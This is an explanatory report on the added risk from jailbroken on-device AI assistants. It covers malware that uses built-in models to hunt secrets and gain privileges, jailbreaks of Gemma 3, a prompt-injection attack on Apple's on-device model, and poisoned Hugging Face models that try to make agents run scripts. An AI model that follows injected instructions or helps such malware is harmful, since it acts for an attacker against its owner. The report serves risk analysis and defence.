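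In the demonstration, a small version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code that secretly deleted files from a dataset for training another AI model. Oesch and colleagues call the demonstration preliminary and give no success rate. The attack required the victim to have installed Gemma 3 through Ollama, which few people have done.

The security company Dreadnode built prototype malware for computers that come with a model, such as Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated AI chip and ship with a small model from the Phi family. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, describes how the program used Phi-3-mini to find a badly configured Windows service, gain administrator rights through it and leave a file as proof. The developer first had to write special tools for the model and refine its instructions with Claude Code, Anthropic's much more capable coding system. Dreadnode called such malware "fairly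 straightforward to implement" but said that for now it would run only on high-end desktops and Copilot+ PCs.

The best-known example, PromptLock, came from university researchers rather than criminals. In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, meaning software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write its code as it ran, and ESET never saw it in an attack. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and colleagues had built it as a research prototype. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, they had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware, without clearly marking it as academic work, and it didn't function outside the laboratory.

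PromptLock is also weak evidence about built-in models, because it uses gpt-oss-20b, which needs about 10 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per weight. Most victims' computers could not run that model. A good gaming computer can, so *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) overstates the requirement by saying that it needs server-class hardware.

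### The model inside Chrome

Far more people have the desktop version of Gemini Nano that Google now includes in its Chrome browser. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* reports that Chrome installs the 4.27-gigabyte model on suitable computers without asking. *Chrome's 4GB AI Model Is Installed On Millions Of PCs* (Hamilton, 2026) reports that millions of computers have it.

Fleshman and Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, tested how useful this model would be to an intruder who already controlled an ordinary user's account. In one task, the model had to find the files containing passwords or other secrets in a set of 500, half of which contained them. It found 93%. About 35% of the files it flagged were false alarms when the harmless files contained realistic decoys, and 10% when they were ordinary code.

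Those rates would produce mostly false alarms on a real computer, where hardly any files contain secrets. If the second test had the same even split, the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless files. On a computer with 10,000 files, 20 of which held secrets, it would find about 19 of the 20 and raise roughly 1,000 false alarms. The intruder would still have only about 1,000 files to check instead of 10,000. At the 1.4 seconds per request that Fleshman and Lucas measured on a laptop's graphics chip, the search would take nearly four hours.

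Fleshman and Lucas also staged a complete operation in which the model had to read a password from a photograph of a desk, open an encrypted archive, find the one file of five that held a private key, and copy it to another folder. The model succeeded in 60% of runs when given only a general goal, and in 82% (41 of 50) when given a numbered plan and a running checklist. In two of the nine failures it copied the wrong file, and in the other seven it misread the password and ran out of permitted steps.

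Small models also failed at long plans in AgentFloor. This weakness gives a victim little protection, because an attacker can prepare the plan beforehand with a much stronger model, as Dreadnode's developer did with Claude Code. However, the staged operation was a single scenario that the researchers designed themselves, and a fixed plan would be harder to write for a computer whose contents the attacker didn't know.

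### What the built-in model saves an intruder

Fleshman and Lucas did not compare the model with other tools for the same job, so their success rates don't measure uplift. An intruder has several alternatives, and the built-in model has some advantage over each.

| What the intruder could use instead | Advantage of the built-in model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scripts that search for secrets | Can interpret images and text that fixed rules would miss |
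| Copying the files and analysing them elsewhere | Much less data has to leave the victim's network |
| A remote AI service | No traffic to the service, and no account for its provider to close |
| A small model carried by the malware | No extra download of up to several gigabytes |
| A larger open-weight model on a hijacked computer | No need to find a computer with a powerful graphics card |

Malware in circulation has mostly used remote AI services. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action. Providers can interfere with such malware, as Google did when it disabled accounts and other resources connected with PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that requested new code from Gemini to help it avoid antivirus software. A provider cannot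 cut off a model that runs on the victim's computer, and in Fleshman and Lucas's trials, running one produced no network traffic for a defender to notice.

Malware that carries its own model is becoming more practical. Hortea and colleagues tested seven models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on two tasks, listing a computer's files and creating a hidden way back in. When given examples and step-by-step instructions, the largest model produced at least one working program in nearly every set of five attempts. Someone able to write such detailed instructions could probably write the program too, so the main benefit to an attacker is code that differs from one victim to the next. The largest model takes up about 3 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the researchers consider even models of this size too demanding for widespread use in malware. Using a model already installed on the device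 avoids the download but still requires the memory and processing power to run it.

An attacker who wants a stronger model can run it on other victims' hardware. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and released it on an isolated test network of 33 machines. The worm brought its own open-weight model, small enough for one graphics card, so no victim needed to have a model installed. Infected machines with such a card ran the model and handled requests from the other infected machines. Over a week, the worm took control of an average of 23.1 machines. Every machine had at least one known weakness and none had active defences, so a real company's network should be harder to overrun.

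The built-in model therefore gives an intruder the most extra help when a computer has no powerful graphics card nearby and its network is closely watched or cut off from the internet. In other cases, it saves the intruder some trouble but enables little that was impossible before.

No confirmed attack appears to have involved malware using a model that came with the victim's device. The closest case is QuietVault, a program that steals login credentials. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* reports that QuietVault used AI command-line tools already on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. Programmers install such tools themselves, and the tools usually send requests to a large model on a company's servers. QuietVault therefore shows that criminals will use AI they find on a computer, but it doesn't show that they want a small model.

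### Refusals are a weak defence against malware

Oesch and colleagues found that Gemma 3 wrote a function to list every file in a folder but refused an openly malicious request. A jailbreak then got it to comply, though they don't report whether the resulting code worked. They needed few jailbreaks because most of a cyberattack consists of tasks that administrators also do, such as searching for files or starting a program when the computer starts. The model wrote code for these tasks without refusing. It also handled each request separately, so it never processed the whole attack at once.

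None of the nine failures in Fleshman and Lucas's 50 planned runs came from a refusal. Reading a note, opening an archive and copying a file are all things the device's owner might ask for. Some malware can also work around a refusal, such as the Windows program described in Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude*, which can switch models or skip the AI step.

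Oesch and colleagues still argue that companies should treat safety tuning as a security feature, because an attacker can't choose which model a victim has, and a jailbreak that works on one may fail on another. An uncensored model on the victim's computer would remove this obstacle. The argument is sound for models that people install themselves, which vary from one computer to the next, but weaker for Chrome, because an attacker who knows that millions of computers have the same model can prepare a jailbreak in advance.

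Most of the harm in these cases would come from the model being present and able to run. Stronger refusals would make openly malicious requests less likely to succeed, but an intruder could complete much of the work without a jailbreak, so little of the harm is marginal harm from jailbreaking.

### Hostile text that steers the assistant

An assistant that summarises an email has to process everything the sender wrote, including any text meant as an instruction. In prompt injection, an attacker uses such text to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the owner's, without needing to install anything on the device.

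RSAC's attack on Apple's on-device model, which worked in 76 of 100 trials, is the best-documented case on a phone. The published example makes the assistant insult its user. RSAC doesn't report stealing or changing anyone's data, so the 76% measures control over the model's output, not the success of a complete attack.

An attacker with that control could affect only the data and functions available to the app using the model. RSAC's examples are health records in a fitness app and family videos in an editing app. The attacker could mislead the user of an app that only displays a summary, and could also alter records in an app that lets the model change them.

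RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people were using apps open to the attack. It counted App Store reviews for apps that Apple had named in September 2025 as using the model, and assumed that 0.5% to 5% of customers write a review, which alone produces a tenfold range. Even 1 million is only 0.5% of the 200 million capable devices that RSAC estimated for December 2025, although more apps have probably adopted the model since.

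RSAC told Apple about the problem on 15 October 2025, and Apple fixed it in version 26.4 of its operating systems. RSAC had seen no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside its own research.

A stronger model on the attacker's own computer is no substitute here, because it can't change what the victim's assistant does. This risk would not exist if the app's developer had left out AI features. If the developer had instead built in an open-weight model such as Gemma 4, hostile text could have steered that model too, without Apple's filters in the way. Compared with that, Apple's model may well reduce harm. Because apps share Apple's model, an attack that works in one may work in many, but Apple can also protect all of them with a single update.

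Refusals help even less against prompt injection than against malware. "Delete yesterday's workout" is harmless when it comes from the phone's owner but harmful when it comes from a stranger's email. Safety tuning that teaches a model to avoid dangerous subjects doesn't teach it to tell the owner's requests from a stranger's. Filters that look for offensive language would also be unlikely to block a politely worded but false summary.

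Attackers have put hostile instructions inside downloadable models too. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of nearly 3.3 million public model repositories that found five malicious ones, downloaded 2,428 times in total. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) explains that two contained a Windows trojan and the other three tried to make AI agents download and run a script. At least four had names advertising them as uncensored. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November 2026, but one of the files was still available through Ollama. The number of victims is unknown because a download doesn't show that anyone triggered the harmful part.

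These cases slightly complicate the comparison for people who misuse their own devices, because jailbreaking the built-in assistant avoids the small risk that a downloaded uncensored model will attack their computer.

### Permissions and hardware

A built-in model doesn't give malicious software access to anything new, though it can help the software read a user's files faster. When Fleshman and Lucas told Google that software could get past Chrome's requirement that a user click before the first download, Google marked the report "Won't Fix". This follows Chrome's general policy that software running under a user's account can already do whatever that user can.

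Phones restrict intruders further because their operating systems normally stop one app from reading another's files, whether or not the intruding app uses AI. None of the malware demonstrations described here targeted a phone, so they are better evidence about laptops than about the assistants on iPhones and Android devices.

Prompt injection is different because the assistant may have permissions that the attacker lacks. Fleshman and Lucas cite a 2026 flaw that let a browser extension with only basic permissions take over Chrome's Gemini panel and reach the camera, microphone and local files. The flaw was dangerous because of the panel's access, so limiting what an assistant can access can protect its owner even when a prompt injection succeeds. Such limits will matter more as assistants become able to do more.

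Hardware limits are already loosening on PCs. In Fleshman and Lucas's tests, Chrome's model ran on an ordinary processor, taking about 3.7 seconds per request instead of 1.4. Companies can block the model with either of two settings, but both are off by default and also disable legitimate features. Fleshman and Lucas suggest that browsers show people when a website is using the model, as they already do for the camera and microphone.

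## Whether existing open models are the right baseline

A jailbroken phone assistant adds little harm mainly because people can already download a more capable open-weight model. This reasoning takes today's open-weight models as given. Several researchers object that if every developer reasons this way, each new model will look safe compared with the ones already released, and nobody will take responsibility for the total harm.

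### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

A 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, names the two main options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews AI developers' safety policies and finds that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

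A hypothetical example shows why the choice of baseline matters. Suppose 100 serious incidents a year would happen without AI, and a post-AI test approves any model that raises the current number by no more than 10%. Ten developers then each release a model in turn, and each model raises the number by exactly 10%.

| Release | Incidents before | Incidents after | Increase over post-AI baseline | Increase over pre-AI baseline |
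|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 110 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 4th | 133 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5th | 146 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 236 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

All ten models pass, and incidents rise to 2.6 times their original number. The allowance also grows, from 10 additional incidents for the first model to about 24 for the tenth. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth. It accepts comparisons with other models as one measure among several, but calls relying on them for open-weight releases "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

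A pre-AI test with a limit of 50% would have stopped the fifth release, but it would also block some models that add no incidents. For example, an eleventh developer might release a model only as dangerous as the fifth. If people use the most capable model they can get, this release would add no incidents, yet it would fail the test by the same margin as the fifth did.

A regulator therefore needs the pre-AI baseline to see how far the total risk has risen and the post-AI baseline to see what one more release would change. According to the workshop paper, developers should state which baseline they are using and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

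On 3 December, DeepSeek published a risk management policy that relies largely on a post-AI baseline. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes its three tiers. A model that is less capable in a risky field than the strongest existing open-weight model falls into the lowest tier, and DeepSeek may release its weights after an ordinary safety assessment. A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis and an ethics committee's approval. One that reaches the frontier must also have a documented safety margin below DeepSeek's "red lines", its limits on acceptable risk.

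The boundary of the lowest tier moves up whenever anyone releases a stronger open-weight model, so a model that needed committee approval one year could skip it the next without a change in policy. DeepSeek has partly allowed for this. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. How much this helps depends on whether a high cumulative figure can stop a release.

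### Companies that compare themselves with competitors

Closed developers have used similar reasoning about their safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models.

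OpenAI's version was the most detailed. If another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own. It would first have to rigorously confirm the facts and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

The promise to be more protective means little when the comparison is with an uncensored open-weight model. Almost anything is more protective than a model with no safeguards.

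According to Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, a company that wants to lower its safeguards because of another model has to establish three things: that the other model is as dangerous as its own, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. They doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed the stricter protections it had applied, and companies know much less about their rivals' models.

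The first two steps are easier when the rival model is open-weight, because anyone can download it, test it and see how easy it is to remove its refusals. For a phone assistant, nearly all of the difficulty is in the third step. The table lists Williams and colleagues' conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same, and the last column applies them to a phone maker that drops its safeguards because uncensored open models exist.

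| Condition | Why it may fail | For a phone assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoers know about the other model | They may know only the famous product | Probably false for many casual users |
| They can switch to it easily | Open models can be harder to run than hosted ones | True for anyone willing to install an app, but some people won't |
| Using both models gives no extra benefit | Each may be good at something the other can't do | Probably true, as an open model can do nearly everything the assistant can |

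Williams and colleagues consider the last condition the least likely to hold in general. For example, someone might ask a strong hosted model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a project and use a weaker, uncensored model for the parts the hosted one refuses. A jailbroken phone assistant could serve as the weaker model, but it adds little because an uncensored copy of Gemma 4 could do the same.

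These conditions apply only to misuse. The harm from bad health advice and from conversations that encourage self-harm grows with the number of people exposed, so a second unsafe product adds harm even if it is identical to the first.

Williams and colleagues also think that the practice could weaken safety standards even if every company measured risk perfectly. One careless developer could lead all the others to lower their safeguards at once. Or each company could make a small, defensible reduction, and nobody would notice the total. They contrast this with a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. That rule also compares a product with what already exists, but it sets good current practice as the minimum, whereas the AI companies' clauses let them justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the worst current practice.

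### Objections to the concept itself

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether as a standard for judging people who endanger others. They compare AI developers to a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses. If its poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, they argue, that risk is unacceptable even if another laboratory is equally careless.

The example is weaker than it looks, because the second laboratory's marginal risk is large. If the two risks are independent, the second laboratory raises the monthly chance of at least one pandemic from 1% to 1.99%, adding almost as much risk as the first. Both would therefore fail a marginal risk assessment. Biosecurity assessments do sometimes take into account what other laboratories are doing. Williams and colleagues note that one more laboratory working on a familiar virus may count as a relatively low added risk,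 though under strict regulation.

Unlike leaky laboratories, models that could be misused can replace one another. Suppose an attacker can try every available model and needs only one that can help, and each model has an independent 80% chance of being good enough. A second model raises the attacker's chance of finding help from 80% to 96%, and a third raises it to 99.2%, a gain of only 3.2 percentage points. If the models share the same gaps in knowledge, the third adds even less.

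The critics can accept this arithmetic and still object to the policy it leads to. Most of the risk comes from the first model, so every later developer can use it as an excuse, and developers about to release at the same time can use each other. The critics argue that developers should agree not to build anything that poses an unacceptable risk. Considering only what one company changes assumes that the others' behaviour is fixed, when an agreement might change it. This argument has limited force for phone assistants, since an agreement among phone makers would not remove any open-weight models from the internet.

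Another complaint is that developers can split one large increase into many small releases, each of which passes. If ten companies each add 1% a month, together they add about 10%. A yearly limit on the combined increase would prevent this, but somebody would have to enforce it and divide the allowance among competitors.

### The case for lighter safeguards

A safeguard that changes no outcome still costs developers time and money, and ordinary users still put up with its mistaken refusals.

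Tse and colleagues therefore scale their recommendations to a model's distance from the closed frontier. An open-weight release that exceeds the frontier would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A release that matches the frontier would get standardised tests and shared safety guidance. They consider simplified testing and self-governance by the developer community enough for releases well below it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports this kind of grading, arguing that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ too much in capability and risk for a single standard to suit them.

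Distance from the frontier is relative, so it can mislead in the same way as a post-AI baseline. A model can stay a year behind a fast-moving frontier and still become dangerous. Tse and colleagues guard against this with a separate, absolute test. They recommend an unrestricted release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and any uncensored or maliciously retrained version. They also warn that small increases compound from one release to the next, and want developers to review the release threshold periodically.

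In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that open-weight AI will be sustainable in the long term but would not spend effort on banning it now. His reason is that governments resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly after a small one. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a minor attack should come first and provoke a ban. In the meantime, people keep the benefit of AI that belongs to them and isn't bound by a company's rules.

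If Alexander is right, risk cannot climb very far without anyone noticing, and the case for a post-AI baseline depends on that. He concedes the argument's main weakness: bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there might be no attack between the twofold and thousandfold stages. A ban after the first disaster would also come too late for models that people had already downloaded. Waiting is less risky for phone makers, because they can still update the assistant.

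### What each baseline implies for a phone assistant

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 people, 0.2% succeed with web search, 0.5% with the jailbroken assistant and 3% with a strong open-weight model. The assistant therefore raises the success rate if the baseline is web search, but not if it is the open-weight model.

| What people have without the assistant | Successes without it | Successes with it | Added by the assistant |
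|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI baseline: everyone has only web search | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Post-AI baseline: everyone uses the strong open model | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Actual habits: 900 use the open model, 100 use web search | 27.2 | 27.5 | 0.3 |

Marginal harm depends on the last row. The pre-AI baseline overstates that figure tenfold because it includes 900 people who already have something better, and the post-AI baseline omits it completely because it is based on the assumption that everyone uses the best model available. Kapoor and colleagues ask what people would do otherwise, and for a phone assistant, the most useful of the three answers is the third, which is based on how people behave.

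In the example, successes rise from 2 in a world with only web search to 27.5 once both the open-weight model and the assistant are available. The open-weight model had already added 25.2 of those 25.5 successes before the assistant arrived. Concern about the cumulative increase therefore applies mainly to the release of strong open models, since removing the assistant would prevent only 0.3 successes.

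The worry about a rising baseline mostly doesn't apply to a weak model. In the series of ten releases, the total rose because each model was more dangerous than all the earlier ones. A post-AI baseline depends on the most dangerous model available, so a phone assistant weaker than Gemma 4 31B does not raise it. The developer of the next large model therefore cannot use the assistant to make its own release look safer.

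If a phone maker compares each year's model only with last year's, every upgrade may look minor, even as the help available to people who use only their phone's assistant grows a good deal over several years. Comparing each new model with the tools those people had in a fixed year, such as 2023, would show that growth.

The open models that make Apple's assistant look harmless are mostly other companies' work, but Google itself published Gemma 4, the basis of Gemini Nano 4. Google can reasonably say that jailbreaking the phone's version adds little risk beyond Gemma 4, but that doesn't address how much risk Gemma 4 added. If a company's own open models counted as the baseline, it could make any product look harmless by publishing the weights first. A fair assessment of Google would therefore treat the two releases as one decision and compare them with open models from other developers.

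### Responsibility for a product

In the earlier example of the $500 fraud, the assistant wrote the email the victim received, even if its marginal harm was zero. Whether the assistant's maker bears any responsibility is a separate question from whether the fraud would have happened anyway.

Courts have faced the same problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill without its mine. Because accepting that defence would leave nobody liable, courts in some jurisdictions hold every company responsible for failing to protect the worker. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims when several models contribute to one person's harm, though they did not carry out a full legal analysis.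 They think the legal risk is greater for a company that introduces a safeguard and later weakens it because a competitor has none, since that company would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

The comparison with asbestos mines only partly fits phone assistants. Every mine exposed the worker to asbestos, but an assistant that a fraudster never opened contributed nothing to the fraud. This kind of responsibility covers harms the assistant contributed to, even if many other models could have been used instead. It is weaker when the user deliberately defeated the safeguards, because most of the blame then belongs to the user.

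Phone makers still have a duty to take reasonable care, regardless of how many uncensored models are on Hugging Face. Phone owners did not choose the model on their phones, and some owners are children, so a phone maker has more reason for care than someone who posts weights for programmers. Reasonable care would include refusing plainly harmful requests, offering a helpline number to someone in crisis, and repairing known weaknesses, as Apple did after RSAC's report.

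Marginal harm matters more for stricter measures, such as refusing every prompt that contains a medical term, because a phone maker would need evidence that they prevent enough harm to justify making the model less useful to ordinary users.

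## What would change if phones ran more capable models

A jailbroken assistant adds little harm today because its model is small and stronger open-weight models run on the same hardware. Both facts could change. Apple has found a way to run a much larger model on a phone, and developers make models of a given size more capable every year.

### Twenty billion parameters in flash storage

A language model normally has to fit in a phone's working memory, which is faster but much smaller than the flash storage that holds photos and apps. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced, announced in June 2026, keeps its 20 billion parameters in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time.

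Most of the parameters belong to "experts", blocks of weights that the model can use or leave out. A small network selects experts based on the prompt. The phone copies these from flash into working memory and combines them with a set of shared experts that are always active. The result runs like an ordinary model of 1 to 4 billion parameters. During the reply, the model periodically selects again, and the phone swaps experts in and out. Apple sets the number of active parameters in advance for each feature, and used 1 billion in its tests of dictation and the new voices.

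Most sparse models choose experts separately for each token, which would be too slow if the experts had to be loaded from flash storage. If a request needs 4 billion active parameters at 2 bits each (1 gigabyte) and the flash delivers an assumed 2 gigabytes per second, loading a completely new set of experts for every token would take half a second per token. Loading a new set every 32 tokens would average about 16 milliseconds per token, and less if many of the experts stayed the same.

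Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, found that the real interval is about 32 tokens. Because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, Simon took external measurements on a MacBook Pro without opening any model files. The model's file is 4.95 gigabytes, or about 2 bits per parameter. Just after a long request, the model and its safety filters used about 2 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 15 for an open model of the same class run in the usual way.

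The model saves memory and power but isn't especially capable. It came last of the four models Simon tried on 20 maths problems, and Apple still advises developers against using it for maths or code.

The new model reached the public with iOS 27 in September 2026. *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that Apple's AI features need up to 14 gigabytes of storage on newer iPhones, up from 8. Few phones can run the new model so far. *iOS 27's most advanced on-device AI needs 12GB of RAM* (TechSpot, 2026) notes that most iPhones have less than 12 gigabytes of memory, and *Only 3 iPhones are getting the best version of Siri AI* (Metz, 2026) counted three suitable iPhone models in June. On a Mac, any script can query Apple's model with one short command, so both the owner and any malware running under the owner's account can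 use it more easily.

Apple promised a technical report for later in the summer, but none seems to have appeared. In late October, Simon noted that the model still had no model card, the summary of abilities and limits that developers usually publish.

### How quickly small models improve

Researchers at Tsinghua University proposed a "densing law" to describe how much capability developers fit into each parameter. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures a model's capability density, which is roughly

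density = parameters a reference model would need to do equally well ÷ parameters the model has

A 3-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The law holds that the highest density among open models grows exponentially:

ln(density) = A × months + B

*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) fitted A and B to 29 open models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months, or increased about twelvefold in a year (2^(12 ÷ 3.3) ≈ 12). If that rate continued, in about 22 months a 4-billion-parameter model would match today's 400-billion-parameter models on the same kinds of test.

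*Small models, big threats* (2026) found a similar figure in the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard. The model size needed to reach a given score fell about tenfold in a year. The paper warns that developers may have tuned their models to these tests, in which case real ability has grown more slowly than the scores suggest. *Densing Law of LLMs* also acknowledges that current methods can't measure a model's absolute capability.

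The trend disappears when a test measures stored facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) covers 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A tenfold increase in parameters raised a model's score by about 15 percentage points, or about 4.5 per doubling. If density also doubled every 3.5 months for facts, scores at a fixed model size would have risen by about 15 points a year. They rose by 1.6 points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero.

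Better training can therefore improve a small model's reasoning, but storing more facts requires more parameters, which is why flash storage matters. By the same relationship, going from 3 to 20 billion parameters would add about 12 points (15 × log₁₀(20 ÷ 3)). Apple's model may gain less, because it stores each parameter in only about 2 bits and uses only a fraction of its parameters for each request.

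Better reasoning would help a would-be hacker almost immediately, since writing short programs depends on it. Someone attempting laboratory work also needs obscure facts, and a phone's model will probably take longer to gain many of those. An assistant that can search the web could supply some of them.

### Overtaking the open models

In the earlier invented example, 900 people used an open model with a 3% success rate and 100 used web search with a 0.2% success rate. The next table shows the effect of raising the assistant's success rate, assuming that people use the best tool they are willing to try.

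| Assistant's success rate | Who does better because of it | Expected successes | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | The 100 web-search users | 27.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.5% | The 100 web-search users | 28.5 | 1.3 |
| 3% | The 100 web-search users | 30 | 2.8 |
| 5% | All 1,000 people | 50 | 22.8 |

At a 3% success rate, the assistant matches the open model, and expected successes total 30, compared with 27.2 without the assistant. The added harm is more than nine times what it was at 0.5%, but still only about a tenth of the total. Above 3%, the 900 open-model users also gain from switching to the assistant, so the added harm rises ten times as fast with each further improvement.

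A built-in model could overtake the open ones through better training. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple distilled its 2026 models from Google's Gemini, meaning it trained them to imitate the larger model's output. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini*, citing The Information, says Google gave Apple complete access to Gemini in Apple's own data centres. Apple can train its small models on Gemini's reasoning as well as its answers, while outside developers using a public chatbot normally see less. But Google could give its open Gemma models the same advantage, so Apple's lead over them would partly depend on what Google chose to publish.

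Apple also limits how much memory each app gets, while its own model can stay loaded all day. But other software can also run models from flash storage. *Paging the Experts* (2026) describes Routide, which does this with a public sparse model on an iPhone. Bonsai 27B shows that compression alone can fit a much larger open model into the memory an app is allowed.

One sign that jailbroken built-in models add risk would be an independent test in which the built-in model beats every open model that runs acceptably on the same phone, with refusals removed from both. Simon's maths test suggests the opposite, but it is weak evidence because it used only 20 problems and ran on a Mac. Even a clear win would matter less for people with a gaming computer or an internet connection, who could still use a stronger model.

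### Capabilities where a little more access is dangerous

A few extra people using a model for scams or harassment add a little extra harm. But if a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, a single extra user who succeeded could kill millions of people.

COVID-19 killed roughly 30 million people. Suppose free access to such a model raised the chance of a comparable pandemic by 0.1 percentage points a year. That would add 30,000 expected deaths a year (30 million × 0.001). If phone assistants accounted for 1% of that increase, they would add 300 expected deaths a year, far more than they plausibly cause through fraud or insults. Nobody knows the true increase, which depends heavily on how many people would try to cause a pandemic.

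If an open model with the same capability is available, almost all of the harm comes from that model, and phone assistants might account for much less than 1%. Someone prepared to spend months in a laboratory is unlikely to be put off by having to install an app. The assistant would matter mainly for people who start out of curiosity and wouldn't have looked for a tool.

Some people who expect open models of this kind to cause many deaths still don't want to campaign against releasing them. They think losing human control of much more advanced AI is an even greater danger, and that open weights reduce it by letting outside researchers retrain models and study how they work. A phone's built-in model offers much less of this benefit because researchers can't examine its weights. So even if the argument justifies publishing an open model that dangerous, it gives a phone maker little reason to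 ship one.

Developers' own safety tests would probably give the first warning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*). Those were large models on company servers. A similar announcement about a model that runs on a phone would mean that the phone maker could no longer rely on the model being too weak to help with such weapons.

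### A tighter supply of open models

The marginal harm from a jailbroken on-device assistant can also rise if open models stop improving or become harder to get. For example, on 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners could use it in the meantime, in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

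The delay was temporary, and the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, now offers the weights and shows 410,074 downloads in a month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. Z.ai's partners had two weeks to test the model before attackers could download it, but the delay did not change the long-term supply of open models.

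It also had no direct effect on what people can run on a phone, because GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and would take up about 376 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. The supply of small open models such as Gemma 4 matters much more for comparison with a phone assistant.

Even if developers permanently stopped releasing open-weight models, the existing ones would remain in circulation while phone assistants kept improving. If the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance kept halving every 3.3 months, a 4-billion-parameter assistant would match today's Gemma 4 31B on reasoning tests in about ten months. It would take longer to match the open model's factual knowledge.

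People could also keep improving the old models. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from further training. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks, the new version completed 105 within two hours, compared with 29 for the old one. A skilled team with enough computing power might make similar improvements to other weights that are already public.

A two-week delay is therefore a weak sign of tightening. A stronger sign would be if Google or the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing small models, or if a law restricted them. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

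### Power to act across apps

A jailbroken assistant that can only write text leaves its user to do everything else, such as finding victims for a scam and sending the messages. An assistant that could look up contacts, send messages and fill in forms would remove much of that work. A downloaded model on the same phone couldn't easily replace it because the operating system limits each app's access to other apps. On a laptop, open models can already control other software, so the built-in assistant would have less of an advantage.

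Apple currently runs its most demanding work on servers. It assigns "agentic tool use", in which a model carries out tasks with other software, to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its largest server model. Apple can change that model without waiting for owners to update their phones. But its servers don't store users' data, so Apple can't search old conversations for misuse as OpenAI can. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* also lists tool use among the new on-device model's features, so more of this work may move to the phone.

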